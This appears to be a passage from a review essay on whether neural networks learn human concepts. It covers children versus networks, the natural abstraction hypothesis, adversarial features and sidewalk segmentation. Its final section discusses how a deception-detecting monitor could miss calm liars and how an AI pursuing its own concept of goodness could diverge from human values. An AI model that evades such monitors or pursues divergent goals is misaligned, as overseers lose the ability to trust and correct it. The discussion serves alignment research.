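| Pattern | unclear | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

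Children learned shape easily and had trouble with size, while the network did the reverse. If the network were just a slower learner, it should have done worse than children on all three features, or at least had trouble with the same ones.

The comparison is less even than the table suggests. Each of the children's figures is based on about eight tasks, because there were 18 combinations of conditions and each child did six tasks. Qiu and Leong scored the network on every picture, but they scored children on how many of the six true members they picked out, so a child who accepted every drawing would get full marks. The network also had more help, because its training indicated whether each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category, while children only heard "Look at these!" This help makes the network's good results on size less striking and its poor results on shape more so.

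The difference in preferences is still plausible. In everyday life, how large an object looks changes with its distance, so children have good reason to ignore size when they learn what something is called. In these drawings, size is a reliable cue that a network can easily detect. Hermann and colleagues found a similar preference for easily extracted cues in their artificial data.

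## The argument over where concepts come from

A child and a network may learn different categories because they have had different experiences, or because there are many workable ways to divide up the same world. If the world determines which categories are useful, a capable enough network should learn roughly the same ones we do. Otherwise, a match depends on luck or deliberate training. AI safety researchers have argued about this mostly in online essays and interviews, relying more on reasoning than on experiments.

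### Concepts supplied by the world

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from physics. Imagine balls bouncing around a box without losing energy. Tiny uncertainties about their positions soon grow until nobody can predict where any ball is, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict the gas from a distance, or much later, needs those three quantities and has no use for the rest. The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this to ordinary things, and Wentworth splits it into three claims:

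- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind and machine learn roughly the same summaries.

The success of science supports abstractability. Billions of things could affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, yet controlling about a dozen is enough to get the same speed every time. To support convergence, *Natural Abstractions* (2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse can predict how the cat's position and direction will affect it, but not how the movements of individual hairs will. A dog or a robot avoiding the same cat would need the same two facts. By this reasoning, a network that has to predict a lot about streets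 should learn the boundary between road and sidewalk, because it affects nearly everything that moves there.

*Natural Latents* (2025) makes the convergence claim more exact. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a summary. The summary has to account for everything the two parts reveal about each other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

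An observer must also be able to work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that one system's concept will translate into another's. For example, "concrete sidewalk, recently laid" might account for most of what two stretches of the same sidewalk have in common, and an observer who sees either stretch clearly can work it out. A blurred grey strip is not enough, so the guarantee does not hold there. In such cases, a good predictor would use the cars as evidence.

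Image classifiers contain some odd features, but this view can account for them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mentions detectors for "lemon tennis balls". He explains that a classifier only has to do well on a narrow set of pictures, so it can use features that people ignore because they are little use anywhere else. On this account, the odd features are poor concepts that are good enough for ImageNet, and a system that had to predict much more of the world would need general ones, such as objects, causes and three-dimensional space. Shah expected more capable systems to first learn features broadly like ours and perhaps go beyond them later, but he called this an intuition.

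There is some evidence that models are converging on similar representations. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies, more powerful models represented things more similarly than weaker ones did. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which successful models are all alike. MIT researchers went further and proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world. But a 2026 study at EPFL, a Swiss university, re-examined what the similarity scores meant and found a more complicated picture (*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*). Scores might rise for other reasons, such as larger model size, and such a rise would not be evidence of convergence. In Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 vision models, even the most widespread dimension differed a good deal between models.

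Chess provides a cleaner case. McGrath and colleagues (2021) found that the network in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, came to represent many human chess concepts during training. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites this work and calls the question open. This is real convergence, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. But AlphaZero and human players share the same board, rules and goal, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that nobody would think of the concept of a pawn without the game. The chess result shows that the same task can produce the same concepts, which people on both sides could accept.

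### Many other concepts would do

The opposing argument starts from the number of possible categories. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. Any set of them is a possible category, so even pictures this small allow $2^{2^{100}}$ categories. Nearly all of these are useless, but some that look arbitrary are useful. For example, a category made up of the platypus and every bird except the ostrich predicts feathers, flight and eggs about as well as "bird" does. If most human concepts have close variants that predict about as well, training a network only to predict does little to make it learn exactly ours.

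One reply, in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that natural concepts are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. The evidence is how quickly people learn words. Ten yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, categories, so someone who learns a word from ten examples must have started with a short list of likely meanings. (The edges can still be fuzzy. A cluster of points on a graph has an exact centre and spread even if nobody can say whether some outlying point belongs to it.)

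This is a good argument that people share a short list, but the list could come from their brains rather than from the world. A network with different built-in preferences might start with another list. The defenders' best answer is that any learner with limited memory should avoid a concept like "birds except ostriches, plus the platypus", which takes longer to describe than "birds". According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), this pressure toward short descriptions is nearly universal, because every physical system uses resources to compute.

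*Abstractions are not Natural* counters that the pressure to be brief varies between learners. It gives the example of a program that must make the top half of a picture black and the bottom half white. The shortest program sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". A system with no penalty for length could do the same task equally well by storing the right colour for each pixel, without ever forming those two categories. Large networks can store a great many special cases, so this concern extends beyond toy programs.

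People's own concepts also vary with their tools and tasks. The discussion of Wentworth's essay describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island during a voyage and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency port, although it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators found it extremely hard to understand maps drawn from above, even though they had much the same brains as people who use such maps and sailed the same kind of sea. The example counts against the claim that there is a single natural set of concepts. It is compatible with a weaker claim from the same discussion, that the useful sets are few enough for a capable system to learn ours among others.

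### Predictive features that people cannot see

The best experimental evidence for non-human concepts comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. In a well-known case, faint noise turns a classifier's "panda" into "gibbon", although people see no difference. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the noise changes features that really do predict the category. Let $y$ be 1 for sweaters and −1 for shoes, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of some feature in picture $x$, with an average of zero. The feature is useful if

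$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right] > 0$$

and robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst small change $\delta$ that anyone could make to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\,\right] > 0$$

Suppose a fine texture scores 0.1 on sweaters and −0.1 on shoes, and invisible noise can shift the score by 0.3 either way. In ordinary photographs, the score favors the correct label by 0.1, so the texture helps predict sweaters. Under attack, the noise can change that margin to −0.2, which favors the wrong label.

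Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks on pictures processed so that only the fragile features could predict the labels. These networks still did well on ordinary test pictures, and networks with other designs could learn from the same features. This means the features are real patterns that people miss, rather than accidents of one network or one set of photographs.

This is hard to square with the idea that prediction leads only to human concepts. A defender can say that the task was narrow, as with the lemon tennis balls, and that a fragile texture would be a poor guide for a system that had to work in fog, at a distance and through dirty lenses. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues that gives this some support. They trained classifiers on several copies of each picture at different resolutions and required the answers to agree. Fooling these networks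 took changes that people could recognise. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow, and it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares the way learners converge on concepts to evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both swim fast, but both also started with a spine. Squid, which have no spine, look quite different. Similarly, networks may arrive at a human-like concept of a mountain only if their training includes something like the requirement for agreement across resolutions. Evidence that similar learners converge doesn't prove that every learner would. *An Ontology of Representations* adds that current models learn from a world already filtered through human instruments and theories. This is true of street scenes, because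 people mounted the cameras, chose the categories and drew the outlines.

Shah's idea that networks pass through human-like features as they improve is also disputed. It seems to place concepts on a single scale from worse than ours to better than ours. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects such a scale for ability in general, because AI systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. If concepts also vary in many ways at once, a network could surpass people without ever using concepts like theirs. Uneven ability is only indirect evidence for this. The opposite preferences of children and a network for shape and size are more direct evidence, though that experiment was small.

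*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts in physics and mathematics are likely to become stranger as AI systems improve, because people keep replacing their own concepts in these fields with better ones. Everyday concepts such as tables and trees are the least likely to drift from human ones, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a table than to use the features people use. The same should be true of sidewalks. But this argument applies only to systems that already identify things reliably, and a network that mislabels a street when the cars are gone may not be one of them.

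### Mixtures and stand-ins

Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and probably don't store the human ones in single units. In transfer learning, engineers reuse part of a trained network for a new task and get excellent results with little new data. He takes this as evidence that networks learn something reliable, since features that held only in the original photographs would be useless for the new task. Still, he speculates that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

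He also argues that even if the panda's fur has a texture that suggests a gibbon to the network, the animal's shape should count for more than the texture. The classifier's mistake is then giving texture too much weight, which it could do even if all its cues were human ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead emphasise which features a network has.

Boge (2023), in a paper that Freiesleben discusses, is more sceptical. He argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. A proxy functions like a concept in certain settings without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Someone who has the concept of a sidewalk knows that it is for walking, that it usually runs beside a road, and that it is still a sidewalk when the street is empty. A proxy might produce the right label on busy streets without any of this knowledge.

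The two accounts partly disagree about how much a system must know to have a concept. Freiesleben holds that concepts come in degrees, so he could call a good proxy a partial concept. The requirement that a concept be related to other concepts is also hard to test in a segmentation network, which has no way to express that sidewalks are for walking. It is easier to test whether a network fails in a new setting, and both accounts treat such failure as a shortcoming.

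*Some thoughts on human abstractions* suggests another possibility. Training on human writing rewards a language model for learning how people decide that something is a tree, which may differ from what a tree is. Segmentation networks similarly learn from outlines that people drew. An annotator would probably also look at the parked cars to identify a blurry grey strip. If so, a network that uses the cars is partly reproducing how annotators identify objects.

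### Three readings of a failure without cars

Suppose a network labels sidewalks well on ordinary streets but badly once someone erases the cars from the images. It might lack the concept of a sidewalk and use a proxy of the kind Boge describes, labeling whatever lies in certain places around cars. It might have a different concept, such as "the strip between traffic and buildings", which coincides with sidewalks on most streets. Or it might have the right concept but give the cars too much weight, like the classifier that gave the panda's texture more weight than its shape.

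These readings lead to different predictions. The most informative retraining test would freeze most of the network and adjust only the last layer, which can reweight existing features but can't create new ones. In an ablation test, researchers would switch off the units that respond to cars, then check whether a simple classifier could still tell road from sidewalk using the remaining units.

| Test | No concept | A different concept | Right concept, wrong weights |
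|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the last layer on a few streets without cars | Little improvement | Improvement only where the two concepts agree | Large, quick improvement |
| Switch off the car units and read the rest | Road and sidewalk look the same | The rest separates the network's own category, with its own boundary | The rest still separates road from sidewalk |
| Try unfamiliar scenes | Errors wherever cars are missing or out of place, such as a showroom | Errors that follow a consistent rule, such as missing every footpath in a park | Errors mostly where the surface is unclear or the cars point strongly the wrong way |

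Nobody seems to have run the first two tests on roads and sidewalks. In the 2019 test, retraining the network on images with cars erased improved its labels on ordinary streets without cars, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. That fits the wrong-weights reading, but Shetty and colleagues didn't restrict the retraining to the last layer, so the network could have learned a new concept.

Muttenthaler and colleagues brought a network's groupings much closer to people's just by reweighting and recombining its existing features. Hermann and colleagues found networks that rely too much on easy cues. Giving features the wrong weights is therefore the most likely reason a network stops labeling a clearly paved sidewalk correctly, though the evidence is indirect.

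The other readings fit other cases better. SAM 3 tends to mistake airplane-shaped clouds for real airplanes, and these errors seem to follow a rule about shape, which suggests a different concept. The failure on the computer mouse in the 2019 test is the closest to a missing concept, although it might not occur with a sharper picture.

The last two readings can also overlap. If three parked cars outweigh any amount of visible paving, the network will never label that strip a sidewalk, and it makes little practical difference whether its concept or its weights exclude such strips. The distinction matters more to someone trying to repair the network, because new weights are much easier to learn than new features.

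### Why AI safety researchers care

Wentworth's interest in this is practical. People care about things like trees, cars and other people rather than the positions of atoms. To give an AI system a goal that people would endorse, or to check what it is planning, someone has to find those things in the system's own model of the world. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, they should be there. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the opposite extreme, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the system's terms. People would then have no dependable way to aim a very powerful system at what they want.

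As an example of oversight through concepts, Shah suggested that researchers might find a unit that detects whether one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. The experiments on context suggest how such a detector could go wrong. If it learned from dialogues in which liars usually sounded nervous, it might respond to nervousness and miss a calm liar, much as a network can fail to recognize a road when the cars are removed. A test set in which liars were also nervous would not reveal the problem.

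A pessimist can argue that even a small share of mismatched concepts would make oversight much harder. Suppose 5% of a system's concepts don't match ours, and each decision depends on ten concepts. If the mismatches are scattered at random, only about 60% of decisions ($0.95^{10}$) rest entirely on concepts people share. Overseers would also need to know which 5% to distrust. A system with some concepts cruder than ours and others more advanced would be especially confusing, because no single kind of correction would fix both.

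The usual reply is that people's own concepts aren't precise either. Two people can disagree about whether a strip is a sidewalk or a driveway and still give each other directions. Mismatches over borderline cases rarely change a decision, so the 60% is too pessimistic if most mismatches are like this. Shah also expected developers to notice failures while systems were still weak enough to correct. He thought people should aim to oversee systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as humans, which would probably still use broadly human features, and then have those systems help with whatever came next.

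This reply works best when nothing is searching for cases where the concepts differ. Such a search produces adversarial noise, which causes errors that almost never occur by chance. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this to morality. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, has learned something like a general concept of goodness. If that concept agrees with ours only in familiar situations, a system that pursued it hard enough could end up in situations where the two differ. Shah's plan would then depend on finding the differences first, and ordinary test cases, like streets full of parked cars, are unlikely to reveal them.
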